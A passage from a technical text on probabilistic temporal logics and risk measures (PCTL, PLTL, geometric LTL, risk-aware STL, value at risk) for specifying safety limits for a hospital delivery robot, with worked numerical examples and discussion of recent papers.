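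In this example, visiting the desk as well as the laboratory earns nothing extra. Staff who want both visits have to add F lab ∧ F desk as a separate goal and rank it above F lab.

A list of goals can also reproduce the staff's ranking of the three runs from the start of the section. The best goal is to deliver within four minutes and keep half a metre away, the next is to deliver within four minutes, and the last is to deliver within ten and keep half a metre away. This ranks Wide first, Direct second and Detour third. But somebody has to choose the four-minute and half-metre limits, and a run that just misses either one drops to a lower goal, as it would with bands.

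*Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) takes up the problem of learning such preferences from a person's comparisons.

### Incomparable goals and uncertain outcomes

A robot among visitors can't choose its outcome, only a plan that makes some outcomes more likely than others. Comparing two plans therefore means comparing probabilities over outcomes that the staff have only partly ranked. Add a fourth outcome, a spilled sample, which is worse than all the others, and take two plans with probabilities from an example by Rahmani and colleagues:

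| | Laboratory | Front desk | Still in the robot | Spilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious plan | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Bold plan | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |

The *weak* order compares plans by how likely they are, for each outcome, to end there or somewhere better. One plan beats another if this probability is at least as high for every outcome and strictly higher for at least one. Both plans have a 0.5 chance of "desk or better" and a 0.3 chance of "robot or better", but only the bold plan can reach the laboratory, so it ranks higher.

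The *weak\** order compares plans by how likely they are to avoid each outcome and everything worse. The two plans are equally likely to avoid the desk or worse, and equally likely to avoid the robot or worse. The cautious plan avoids a spill with probability 0.8 and the bold plan with probability 0.5, so the cautious plan ranks higher. The *strong* order uses both kinds of comparison, and under it the plans are incomparable. Even after staff have ranked every outcome they can, they still have to decide whether reaching the best outcome matters more than avoiding the worst.

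The orders can also leave plans unranked. Suppose one plan gets the sample to the laboratory nine times in ten and otherwise leaves it at the desk, while another gets it to the laboratory half the time and otherwise keeps it in the robot. None of the three orders ranks the first plan higher, because the second never leaves the sample at the desk. The staff never said that the desk is at least as good as the robot, so their ranking doesn't justify even a one-in-ten chance of the sample ending up there.

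*Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives* (Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu, 2025) uses a coarser measure for games in which an opponent works against the robot. The method gives rank 0 to outcomes that no other outcome beats, removes them, gives rank 1 to those that no remaining outcome beats, and so on. The laboratory gets 0, the desk and the robot get 1, and a spill gets 2. These ranks are enough to find a strategy with the best guaranteed outcome, but they can suggest preferences that nobody stated. If the staff add "back on the ward" as worse than the desk and better than a spill, but don't compare it with the robot, it gets rank 2 while the robot keeps rank 1, as if the staff preferred the robot.

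Rahmani and colleagues turn each question in their orders into a separate objective of maximising the probability that a plan ends in a certain set of outcomes. They prove that a plan is not dominated if no other plan improves one objective without worsening another. Many plans usually pass this test, and their program finds one by weighting the objectives and maximising the weighted total.

Those weights then determine the choice between outcomes the person didn't rank. In a case study by Rahmani and colleagues, a bee robot with a limited battery pollinates a garden while rain and a bird interfere. The owner most wants it to pollinate tulips first and then another flower, but doesn't rank "only tulips" against "two kinds of flower, starting with daisies or orchids". The researchers computed plans for 1,000 random sets of weights. One plan had a 69% chance of the two-flower outcome and an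 18% chance of tulips only, while another had chances of 1% and 74%. Neither plan dominates the other, and only the random weights determined which one the robot would follow.

The same weights can also lead to opposite choices when the robot becomes less reliable. With equal weights and perfectly accurate movement, the plan had a 70% chance of tulips only and a 5% chance of the two-flower outcome. When each move had a 70% chance of going in the intended direction, the chance of tulips only fell to 12% and the chance of the two-flower outcome rose to 82%.

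## Requiring a minimum probability of success

The limit of one touch in a thousand deliveries applies to a *policy*, a rule that picks the robot's next action from what has happened so far. A careful robot may touch a visitor who steps backwards, and a reckless one may finish a delivery without touching anybody. An LTL formula that accepts every run the careful robot might produce must accept some runs that include a touch, so it would also accept a robot that produced such a run on every delivery.

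### Probabilistic computation tree logic

Choosing a policy turns the robot and its surroundings into a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each move between them. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) describes the states of this chain, replacing CTL's "on every run" and "on some run" with a threshold on the probability of a set of runs. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) calls a policy feasible if the starting state of its chain satisfies a given formula.

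Chodil and Kučera (2025), in *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic*, define two kinds of formula:

- A state formula is a proposition, a combination of state formulas with ¬ and ∧, or a threshold such as P≥p[ψ], which is true in a state if the runs from there satisfy ψ with probability at least p. The comparison can also be ≤, < or >.
- A path formula ψ is X φ, φ U φ′ or φ U≤k φ′, where φ and φ′ are state formulas and k limits the number of steps.

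F and G are abbreviations as before, and P≥p[G φ] means that the probability that φ is ever false is at most 1 − p. The contact rule is P≤0.001[F touch], evaluated at the start of a delivery.

Thresholds can be nested. "With probability 0.99, whenever an alarm sounds, the exit is reached within five steps with probability 0.9" becomes

P≥0.99[G(alarm → P≥0.9[F≤5 exit])]

A program evaluates this formula from the inside out. Suppose that when an alarm sounds, the robot might be in the lobby, where its chance of reaching the exit in five steps is 0.95, or in the far wing, where its chance is 0.6. The program marks the lobby as meeting the inner requirement and the far wing as failing it. It then calculates the probability that an alarm ever sounds while the robot is in the far wing. If that probability is 0.008, the whole formula is true, because the probability of this never happening is 0.992,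 above the required 0.99.

### One threshold or several

A simpler option is PLTL, which puts a single probability threshold in front of an ordinary LTL formula. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (Roy, Pote and colleagues, 2025) uses this logic. In PLTL, the alarm rule might become P≥0.9[G(alarm → F≤5 exit)].

The PLTL formula limits the risk over the whole run, while the inner threshold of the PCTL formula limits the risk at each alarm. If ten alarms sound while the robot is in the lobby, and it reaches the exit each time with an independent probability of 0.95, it succeeds all ten times with a probability of about 0.60, so the PCTL formula holds but the PLTL formula fails. The word "whenever" doesn't settle which requirement the staff meant.

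Some PCTL requirements can't be written in PLTL. Suppose one alarm sounds in each of two buildings, and the robot gets out nine times in ten in both. In the first, whether it gets out depends on the crowd after the alarm. In the second, the exit door has jammed before the alarm on one day in ten, and no proposition records this. Every sequence of propositions has the same probability in both buildings, so every PLTL formula has the same truth value in both. The nested formula holds only in the first, because a robot behind a jammed door has no chance of leaving. The staff can't distinguish the buildings from recordings either, however many they collect.

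Conversely, PCTL has no equivalent of P≥0.9[F lab ∧ F pharmacy], which requires the robot to complete both errands with probability at least 0.9. The closest attempt, P≥0.9[F lab] ∧ P≥0.9[F pharmacy], allows a robot that misses one errand on a tenth of its runs and the other on a different tenth, so that it completes both with probability 0.8. The probability of completing both equals P[F lab] + P[F pharmacy] − P[F(lab ∨ pharmacy)], but PCTL can only compare each term with a fixed number, not add or subtract them.

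An extension called L-PCTL allows such sums. According to *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025), allowing them means that no algorithm can always find a policy that satisfies an L-PCTL formula, or determine that none exists, when policies may use memory and randomness. Another logic, PCTL*, covers both PCTL and PLTL by allowing any LTL formula inside a threshold and further thresholds inside that formula.

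### The risk of trying again

The difference between risk per attempt and risk per delivery also affects the contact rule. Suppose that on each attempt to pass a corridor, the robot gets through with probability 0.9, touches someone with probability 0.001, and backs out to try again with probability 0.099. A touch ends the delivery.

Let x be the probability that the delivery ends in a touch. The robot either touches someone on the first attempt or has to start again, facing the same risk x:

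x = 0.001 + 0.099x

So x = 0.001/0.901, or about 0.00111. That is 1,110 touches in a million deliveries, when the staff allowed 1,000. P≤0.001[F touch] is therefore false, although every attempt meets the limit and

P≥1[G(attempt → P≤0.001[X touch])]

is true. Even a single retry takes the risk over the limit, because the first attempt already uses up the whole allowance. If the success rate stays at 0.9, the engineers have to reduce the risk per attempt to about 0.0009.

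The robot could also use another route. Say each attempt takes one minute, and an eight-minute detour is certain to reach the laboratory without meeting anyone. In the table below, the time runs until the delivery or the touch:

| Policy | Probability of a touch | Probability of delivery | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor until it gets through | 0.00111 | 0.99889 | 1.11 min |
| Corridor once, then detour | 0.00100 | 0.99900 | 1.79 min |
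| Always the detour | 0 | 1 | 8 min |

The middle policy meets the contact rule and is much faster than the detour. But a robot that always makes the same choice at the corridor entrance can't follow it. The robot has to remember that it has already tried once, or choose at random each time, entering the corridor with a probability just under 0.91. Ohlmann and colleagues point out that finding policies for PCTL formulas requires both memory and randomness in general, even without nested thresholds.

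### What a threshold leaves out

Katoen stresses in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems* that PCTL formulas are Boolean, so a policy either satisfies one or doesn't. If the threshold is 0.999, a policy that avoids touches with probability 0.9991 counts the same as one that avoids them with probability 0.99999. Over a million deliveries, the first touches someone about 900 times and the second about ten times. A planner that minimises time within the limit will choose the riskier policy whenever it is faster.

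Maximising the probability instead of setting a threshold has the opposite fault. A planner that maximises the chance of delivering without a touch always takes the detour, which adds more than six minutes to the average delivery and prevents one touch in a thousand deliveries. It would choose the detour even if it took eight hours. Neither method accounts for how hard the robot bumps into someone. Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Robotics*, warn more generally that judging a system by averages or probabilities can miss harmful but unlikely events.

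One reply is to add operators for expected cost. With a cost of one per minute, E≤2[F(deliver ∨ touch)] requires the average time until delivery or contact to be at most two minutes, which excludes the policy of always taking the detour. The formula has to include "touch" because, by the usual convention, the expected cost of reaching a target is infinite if there is any chance of never reaching it. Only the middle policy satisfies both this formula and the contact rule. Its average time is 1.79 minutes, but most deliveries take one minute and about a tenth take nine.

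A multi-objective query combines several such requirements and searches for one policy that meets them all. In this example the search is a small linear program. Let a be the expected number of corridor attempts per delivery and b the probability of taking the detour. The robot makes a choice at the start and after every failed attempt, so

a + b = 1 + 0.099a

The probability of a touch is 0.001a, and the average time is a + 8b, which simplifies to 8 − 6.208a. The contact rule limits a to at most 1, so the shortest average time is 1.792 minutes. Ohlmann and colleagues note that linear programming also solves larger problems in polynomial time if the thresholds all concern events to avoid or all concern events to reach.

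The same equations show that avoiding one touch adds 6,208 minutes, or about 103 hours, to delivery time. Staff can probably judge whether that trade-off is worthwhile more easily than they can choose between thresholds of 0.999 and 0.9999.

### Which orderings of policies LTL can express

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, study LTL as a way of ranking policies by their probability of satisfying a formula. They compare it with 16 alternatives, including the standard method in reinforcement learning, which assigns a reward to each move and maximises the expected total, giving less weight to later rewards. They consider only policies that choose actions based on the current state alone.

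An LTL formula can't strictly rank three policies if neither the policies nor their surroundings involve chance. Each policy then produces a single run, which satisfies the formula with probability 0 or 1, so at least two policies tie. The formula therefore can't produce the staff's ranking of Wide above Direct above Detour, even if the planner maximises the probability of success. Rewards can produce such a ranking.

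LTL can also express orderings that discounted rewards can't. For example, the formula G ¬corridor requires that the robot never enter the corridor. A policy that enters it with probability ε at each step satisfies the formula with probability 1 if ε is zero. If ε is one in a billion, the robot will almost surely enter at some point in an infinite run, so the probability of satisfying the formula is 0. The total discounted reward changes only gradually with ε, so it can't reproduce this jump.

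A threshold produces another kind of ordering, in which all policies that meet it are tied and all that miss it are tied below them. Subramani and colleagues prove that no method of scoring individual runs and maximising the expected score can express such an ordering. If the score favours successful runs, a higher probability of success always gives a higher expected score, even above the threshold. LTL has the same limitation when used as an objective, because it scores successful runs 1 and others 0.

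The result is related to a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern. If only finitely many runs are possible, preferences between policies fit an expected score exactly when they obey certain axioms, including independence. Suppose policy A succeeds with probability 0.9995 and policy B with 0.998, so only A meets a threshold of 0.999. If a coin toss before each delivery decides between the original policy and a third policy that succeeds with probability 0.9, both combinations fall below the threshold and tie. But independence requires the combination with A to remain better, because the coin toss changed both options in the same way.

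Subramani and colleagues leave open whether this makes such preferences unreasonable. For the hospital, a threshold makes sense as a limit agreed with a regulator, but it poorly describes how much the staff mind each touch. The paper's proofs that one method can't express another's orderings still apply when policies may use memory, though some of its other results don't.

### Operators that expire at random

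The jump from 1 to 0 is a problem for a robot that learns from experience. After a million steps outside the corridor, it can't determine whether its chance of entering is zero or one in a billion per step, but the probability of satisfying G ¬corridor is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) designed geometric LTL in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* so that a program could learn approximate answers in finite time.

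In geometric LTL, each temporal operator has a fixed chance of expiring at every step. "Always φ" is true if φ holds until the operator expires, and "eventually φ" is true if φ becomes true before then. The name comes from the geometric distribution, which describes how many steps the operator lasts.

For example, if "always" expires with probability 0.001 per step, it lasts about 1,000 steps on average, and the probability of satisfying G ¬corridor is roughly 0.001/(0.001 + ε). This probability is 1 if ε is zero, 0.999999 if ε is one in a billion, and 0.5 if ε is 0.001. A small error in estimating ε now causes only a small error in this probability.

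Littman and colleagues also wanted specifications that work in different environments without adjustment. A reward for delivery and a penalty for touching someone may make a robot careful in a small building and careless in a large one, because discounting makes a delivery worth less when the route is longer. A logical formula specifies the goal and what to avoid without assigning a numerical value to either.

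As with discounting, however, the choice of expiry rate can change which route scores higher. Suppose a shortcut delivers after one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise never delivers, while a safe route always delivers after 20 steps. If "eventually" expires with probability 0.01 per step, the shortcut scores 0.89 and the safe route 0.82. If it expires with probability 0.001 per step, the shortcut scores 0.90 and the safe route 0.98. Ordinary LTL also ranks the safe route higher.

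### Checking PCTL specifications and finding policies

A program can check whether a set of LTL rules contradict each other, but no program can do this for every set of PCTL rules. Chodil and Kučera proved that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary PCTL formula is true in some Markov chain, even if "eventually" and "always" are the only temporal operators. The question had been open for more than 30 years. Their result also implies that no system of inference rules can prove all the PCTL formulas that are true in every Markov chain without also proving some that are not.

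Considering only finite chains doesn't help, since *The General and Finite Satisfiability Problems for PCTL are Undecidable* (2024) proves that version undecidable too. Finite chains also miss some consistent specifications. For example,

P>0[G(¬touch ∧ P>0[F touch])]

means that the robot might never touch anyone, although a touch always remains possible. In a finite chain, a touch that always remains possible eventually happens with probability 1, so the formula is false. It can be true in an infinite chain if the risk shrinks fast enough, perhaps because the robot keeps getting more careful.

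The proof by Chodil and Kučera uses PCTL to describe a machine with counters, and stores each counter's value as a pair of probabilities. A single probability wouldn't work, because a formula can't distinguish one state with the right probability from a mixture of states with the right average. The pairs for 0, 1, 2 and so on are therefore corners of a convex shape. A corner can't be the average of other points in the shape, so every state in the mixture must have the correct pair.

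A program can still check a particular policy on a finite map, since that only requires calculating probabilities. Satisfiability becomes decidable if formulas can only require a probability to be 0, above 0, below 1 or exactly 1, but then no formula can express the contact rule.

Finding a policy is harder than checking one, because the same policy must meet every threshold in the formula, including the nested ones. The problem is NP-complete for policies without memory or randomness. Ohlmann and colleagues list the problem as open for policies with both memory and randomness. They give an algorithm for a fragment called CPCTL, which can express requirements such as "with probability 0.99, the robot stays in places from which it has a 0.999 chance of never touching anyone". The algorithm finds a policy if some policy exceeds all the thresholds. CPCTL excludes "or" and "eventually", so it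 can't express the alarm rule.

### Learning a threshold from examples

Roy and colleagues learn PLTL formulas from two groups of Markov chains, one for good policies and one for bad. Their program tries LTL formulas in order of size and calculates each formula's probability in every chain. If the lowest probability among the good chains exceeds the highest among the bad ones by more than a set tolerance, the program returns the formula with a threshold halfway between the two. If no single formula works, it tries combinations.

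They tested this on a simulated frozen lake, where an agent often slips sideways. The good policies had learned to reach a campsite and avoid holes in the ice, and the bad ones had learned only to reach the campsite. In under two seconds, the program returned P>0.76[G ¬hole]. This formula separates the two groups, but it omits the campsite because both groups went there. A policy that avoided the holes but never approached the campsite would also satisfy it.

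In another test, the task was to visit one campsite and then a second. From ten policies, the program learned only that the agent should reach the second campsite with probability above 0.97. With more policies, it also learned that the agent should visit the first campsite, but not the order of the visits.

The threshold also may not match the risk that people accept, because it depends on which policies the staff supply. Suppose the hospital's good policies avoid touches with probability at least 0.9995 and its bad ones with probability at most 0.998. Roy and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.05, so their program would reject G ¬touch as a way to tell the groups apart. With a much smaller tolerance, it would set the threshold at 0.99875, which allows 1.25 touches per thousand deliveries instead of one.

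PLTL has no nested thresholds, so this method can't learn the alarm rule. *A framework for computing upper bounds in passive learning settings* (2025) extends the theory of learning from examples to full PCTL, again with Markov chains as the examples.

Someone has to obtain those chains, and small risks take a lot of data to estimate. A hospital would need about 3,000 consecutive deliveries without a touch to be 95% confident that the risk is below one in a thousand. *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026) addresses the related problem of finding a controller that meets PCTL requirements, such as "with at least 90% probability, no failure occurs within ten steps", when the system's behaviour is unknown.

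## Limiting risk in continuous motion

PCTL describes a robot that moves between separate states with known probabilities. But a robot's distance from a visitor changes continuously and can only be estimated from noisy sensors. Several extensions of STL therefore add probabilities to statements about measured signals. Some apply the probability to one comparison at one moment and others to the whole formula. A risk of one in a thousand at each moment can add up to a risk of almost one in two for the whole formula.

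### Chance constraints on a single comparison

A chance constraint requires a condition to hold with at least a stated probability. For example,

P≥0.999[d ≥ 0.25]

is true at a given moment if the robot is at least 0.25 m from the nearest person with probability 0.999 or more. Lindemann, Pappas and Dimarogonas (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Nonholonomic Systems under Risk Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, put such constraints where STL has ordinary comparisons and leave the rest of the logic unchanged.

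If the error in d is normally distributed, a planner can turn the constraint back into an ordinary comparison. A normally distributed quantity falls more than 3.09 standard deviations below its mean with probability 0.001. With a standard deviation of 5 cm, the constraint therefore holds exactly when the expected distance is at least 0.25 + 3.09 × 0.05, or about 0.40 m.

The probability reflects what the robot knows, so the robot can also meet the constraint by measuring more accurately. Han, Verhagen and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Space Planning for Risk Signal Temporal Logic via Mixed-Integer Convex Programming*, simulated a robot whose position sensor works well only near two lights. At the start, the robot was too unsure of its position to pass through a narrow gap between two obstacles. The planner sent it to a light and then through the gap, although the formula did not mention measuring.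 However, the plan assumes that every future measurement will match its predicted value.

### Risk at each moment and risk over a run

Yoo and Belta (2015), in *Control with Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic*, allow the threshold to go around a longer formula. In P≥p[ψ], the formula ψ can contain comparisons, "not", "and", "always" and "eventually". Operators outside the brackets combine truth values, as in STL, and operators inside them combine probabilities. Moving "always" across the bracket changes the requirement:

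| Limit | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise | G P≥0.999[d ≥ 0.25] | At every moment, the risk of being too close is at most 0.001 |
| Whole-run | P≥0.999[G(d ≥ 0.25)] | The risk of ever being too close is at most 0.001 |

Suppose a delivery lasts 600 seconds, with one sample per second. In each sample, the robot is too close with probability 0.001, independently of the other samples. The robot meets the stepwise limit, but the probability that it never comes too close is 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.55, so about 45% of deliveries include a violation.

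The stepwise limit allows violations to be independent, spread across as many deliveries as possible, or concentrated in a few. The worst case is spreading them out, so that no delivery has more than one violation and 60% of deliveries have one. If instead every violation comes from a miscalibrated sensor that stays wrong for the whole delivery, only one delivery in a thousand has any.

For "eventually", the stepwise version is stricter. Suppose the robot spends one minute at the laboratory's hatch in every run, but that minute is equally likely to be any of five. Every run includes a visit, so P≥0.9[F hatch] is true, but the probability of being at the hatch never exceeds 0.2 at any given moment, so F P≥0.9[hatch] is false.

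The staff's allowance of one touch in a thousand deliveries is a whole-run limit. Lindemann, Pappas and Dimarogonas remark that their logic can require the risk of hitting an obstacle to stay below a limit at all times, which is a stepwise limit, but can't limit the risk of ever hitting it. They accept that the whole-run version may be more general, but say they left it out to keep the problem tractable. A stepwise limit becomes an ordinary constraint on the robot's path, so existing controllers for STL can handle it even in continuous time. Stepwise limits are still in use, for instance in the planner by Han and colleagues.

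Yoo and Belta's logic can state both limits, but its rules for combining probabilities are exact only in special cases. The logic calculates the probability of "φ and ψ" by multiplying the two probabilities. If φ has probability 0.9, φ ∧ φ therefore gets 0.81, although it means the same as φ. For "always φ", the logic multiplies the probabilities of φ at every moment in the window. For "eventually φ", it multiplies the probabilities that φ fails at each moment and subtracts the result from 1.

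Overlapping time windows cause a milder form of this error. One of their examples is G≤1 F≤3 μ, where μ has probabilities 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6 at times 0 to 4. "Eventually μ" has probability 0.988 for the window starting at time 0 and 0.976 for the window starting at time 1, and the product is 0.964. This product is too low because the two windows share three moments and so tend to succeed or fail together. If μ is independent from one moment to the next, the correct probability is 0.969.

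### Dividing the allowance between moments

A planner can guarantee a limit on the risk of a whole run by dividing that limit among the run's samples, which is called risk allocation. This works because the probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities (the union bound), whether or not they are independent. To keep the total risk over 600 samples to 0.001, the planner can allow each sample a risk of 0.001/600, or about 0.0000017.

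If the errors are normally distributed, the smaller allowance raises the required margin from 3.09 to 4.65 standard deviations, so the robot's expected distance from people has to be 0.48 m instead of 0.40 m. The shares of the total allowance needn't be equal. If the robot spends 20 seconds in a crowded doorway, the planner could give half of the total to those seconds. The margin on top of the 0.25 m would then fall from 0.23 m to 0.20 m in the doorway and rise to 0.24 m elsewhere.

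The allocation can also follow the structure of the formula. *Feedback Motion Planning for Stochastic Nonlinear Systems with Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) works through an existing method for the task "reach the goal and always avoid the obstacle". Half of the allowance goes to reaching the goal and is not divided further, because the robot needs to be at the goal at only one moment, which the planner chooses. The planner splits the other half, for avoiding the obstacle, equally among all the samples.

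The union bound becomes too cautious when samples are close together. A robot that is well clear of a visitor now will almost certainly still be clear a tenth of a second later, but sampling ten times as often divides each sample's share of the allowed risk by ten. With 6,000 samples, the required margin rises to 5.1 standard deviations, although the robot's motion hasn't changed. Continuous time has infinitely many moments, so each share shrinks to zero and the method can't give a finite margin.

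### Bounding the whole run at once

Ma and colleagues avoid the division by bounding the entire motion. Their controller keeps steering the robot back towards a planned path. They use the strength of this correction and the size of the random disturbances to calculate a tube around the path that the robot stays inside for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. They then shrink every target region and enlarge every obstacle by the tube's radius, and look for a path that satisfies the formula with these stricter regions.

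As long as the robot stays in the tube, any comparison whose stricter form holds for the path also holds in its original form for the robot. The formula is first rewritten without negations, so making more comparisons true can never make it false. The robot's run therefore satisfies the original formula with probability at least 1 − δ, however deeply the operators nest. The tube's radius grows slowly as δ shrinks. Reducing the permitted risk from one in a thousand to one in a million enlarges the radius by at most about 40%.

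In tests with δ = 0.001, four simulated vehicles each ran 10,000 times without a failure. A risk of 0.001 would produce about ten failures per vehicle, so the true risk is probably below 0.0003. Some of this caution is unavoidable, because the method counts every departure from the tube as a failure, even one that leads away from the obstacles. The planner may therefore find no path through a gap that the robot could pass safely most of the time. Ignoring the disturbances was far worse. Plans with the original regions succeeded in 0.2% to 50% of runs, and replanning at every step without allowing for risk succeeded in 9% to 78%.

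The guarantee covers continuous time, but the planner checks the path only at sample times, which were 0.05 or 0.1 seconds apart in the simulations.

*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) covers the same kind of guarantee on a whole formula, applied to robots among other moving agents. Conformal prediction sets its margins from errors in past predictions, without assuming that those errors follow a particular distribution.

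If a controller already exists, its risk over a whole run can be estimated directly from recorded runs. Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications*, calculate the robustness of the whole formula for each run and then measure the risk of a low score across runs. Each run contributes a single number, so the risks of separate moments don't have to be combined. Robustness is a lower bound on the disturbance a run can tolerate, so using it overstates the risk rather than understating it. *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (2021) shows that this holds for any monotone risk measure, meaning one that never falls when losses rise. Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues used the method to find the least risky of four lane-keeping controllers in a driving simulator.

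### Measuring how bad the failures are

Suppose two plans each take the robot inside the 0.25 m zone in one delivery in a thousand. The shallow plan enters it by 0.01 m. The deep plan enters it by 0.25 m, which means that the robot touches someone. Both satisfy the whole-run limit. To tell them apart, let the loss of a run be the greatest depth to which the robot enters the zone, or zero if it stays out:

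| | Shallow plan | Deep plan |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of entering the zone | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Value at risk, worst 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 0.1% | 0.01 m | 0.25 m |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 1% | 0.001 m | 0.025 m |

Value at risk is the smallest loss that a run has at most the stated probability of exceeding. It is zero for both plans, because neither exceeds a loss of zero more than once in a thousand runs. A limit on value at risk is equivalent to a chance constraint, as Lindemann, Pappas and Dimarogonas point out in *Reactive and Risk-Aware Control for Signal Temporal Logic* (2021).

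Conditional value at risk is the average loss over a stated worst fraction of outcomes. The shallow plan meets a limit of 0.02 m over the worst 0.1%, but the deep one does not. Over the worst 1%, nine-tenths of the runs in the average have no loss, so both plans' figures are ten times smaller and the same limit is less strict. Papers also differ in how they write the fraction. Lindemann, Pappas and Dimarogonas write 0.8 for the worst 20%, while Akella and colleagues would write 0.2.

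Conditional value at risk adds less to a chance constraint when errors are normal. If the loss is the signed shortfall, 0.25 − d, and its conditional value at risk over the worst 0.1% must be at most zero, the expected distance has to exceed 0.25 m by at least 3.37 standard deviations, compared with 3.09 for a chance constraint with a permitted risk of 0.001. A chance constraint with a permitted risk of 0.00038 would accept exactly the same plans. The two plans above differ because their losses aren't normally distributed.

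Even with normal errors, the two measures can rank plans differently. In an example from the 2020 paper by Lindemann, Pappas and Dimarogonas, a robot must avoid two obstacles and reach a target region, and it knows the position of each only roughly. One path ends at the centre of the target region and the other doesn't. At first, the path to the centre ranked higher on both measures. With twice the variance in the obstacles' positions, it still ranked higher under chance constraints, but the other path ranked higher under conditional value at risk because avoiding the obstacles now mattered more.

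One formula can also use both measures. The 2021 paper requires the robot to reach its destinations with probability at least 0.8 and uses conditional value at risk for collisions. This makes sense if every missed destination is about equally bad but some collisions are much worse than others.

### Combining the risks of parts

In *Control Design for Risk-Based Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Safaoui, Lindemann and colleagues (2020) calculate the risk of violating a formula by combining the risks of violating each comparison in it, much as STL calculates robustness. "And" takes the larger of two risks and "or" the smaller. "Always" takes the largest risk in its window and "eventually" the smallest. A limit on the whole formula then becomes the same limit on each comparison, which keeps planning simple.

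The result usually isn't the risk of violating the whole formula. In this table, risk means the probability of a violation, and all violations are independent:

| Requirement | Recursive risk | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Two rules both hold, each with risk 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| At least one of those rules holds | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| A rule holds in all 600 samples, each with risk 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.45 |

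As with the errands to the laboratory and the pharmacy, the separate risks don't show how often the failures happen together. For probabilities, the recursive method can therefore understate the risk for formulas that use "and" or "always" and overstate it for formulas that use "or" or "eventually". If a formula mixes the two kinds, the estimate can be too high or too low.

This affects even a simple statement about position. Han and colleagues treat "inside the region" as being on the correct side of each edge, and they give each edge its own chance constraint. If the region is a rectangle and the robot may be on the wrong side of each edge with a probability of up to 0.001, it may be outside the region with a probability of almost 0.004. For avoiding a square pillar, the method is too strict, because a chance constraint must hold for one particular side. A robot that is certainly clear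 of the pillar, but equally likely to be on its left or its right, would fail.

Adding the risks of separate hazards gives a safe upper limit on the risk of their total loss under some measures, including conditional value at risk, but not under value at risk. Suppose two hazards each cause a loss of 0.25 m with probability 0.0008 and almost never occur in the same run. At the worst 0.1%, each has a value at risk of zero, but the pair's is 0.25 m because a loss now occurs with probability 0.0016. Akella and colleagues warn against value at risk for joint risks for this reason. Each hazard's conditional value at risk is 0.2 m, and the pair's is 0.25 m, which is below the sum of 0.4 m. If losses can't be negative, adding the parts' conditional values at risk therefore also gives a safe limit for "and", whereas taking the larger value does not.

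In a test by Safaoui and colleagues, two simulated robots had to avoid an obstacle while one of them reached a goal. With no margins for disturbances, that robot missed the goal in 84 of 100 runs. With margins based on risk limits of 0.1 for the obstacle and 0.5 for the goal, it missed in 2 of 100. The limit of 0.5 was a poor prediction of how often the robot would fail. The researchers kept the margins manageable by not enlarging them further for predictions more than one second ahead.

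### Choosing the limit, the loss and the probability model

A risk limit of 0.001 is incomplete unless it specifies the period it covers. If the robot makes 50 deliveries a day, a risk of 0.001 per delivery means one violation every 20 days on average. A risk of 0.001 per day is about 50 times stricter, and a risk of 0.001 per second could allow a violation in nearly half of all ten-minute deliveries. Staff would probably find it easier to choose a number of incidents per month, which an engineer can then convert into a risk limit.

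The choice of loss can determine whether a plan meets a risk limit. Suppose a robot should stay at least 0.25 m from people, and a plan touches someone in one delivery in a thousand but otherwise keeps the robot 1 m from everyone. If the loss is the depth of entry into the 0.25 m zone, the conditional value at risk over the worst 1% of deliveries is 0.025 m, which exceeds a limit of zero. If the loss is the signed shortfall from 0.25 m, the conditional value at risk is −0.65 m, well below the limit, because the 1 m distances in the other deliveries offset the touch. Neither loss accounts for how fast the robot was moving when it touched someone.

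The probability model can matter more than either of these. Safaoui, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Bounded Temporal Logic Control of Continuous-Time Stochastic Systems*, assume only that the mean and variance are known. For a permitted risk η, the margin has to be √((1 − η)/η) standard deviations, which covers every distribution with that mean and variance. With a standard deviation of 5 cm, the robot has to add the following to the 0.25 m:

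| Permitted risk per sample | Normal errors | Any distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 15 cm | 1.58 m |
| 0.0000017 | 23 cm | 39 m |

A hospital robot cannot stay 39 m away from everyone, so a planner that divides its risk allowance among 600 samples must assume something about the distribution's shape.

If that assumption is wrong, the guarantee fails, and it fails most badly for the smallest risks. Suppose the engineers assume normal errors, but the errors follow a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, which makes large errors more common. Safaoui and colleagues used this distribution for the disturbances in their 2020 test. The 15 cm margin then gives a risk of 0.0064 per sample, about six times the intended level, and the 23 cm margin gives 0.0020, about 1,200 times the intended level. If the samples are independent, about 70% of ten-minute deliveries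 include a violation, instead of the intended one in a thousand.

An error in the mean also greatly increases the risk. If the sensor overestimates every distance by 10 cm, the 15 cm margin shrinks to about 5 cm, and the risk per sample rises from 0.1% to about 14%, even if the errors are otherwise normally distributed.

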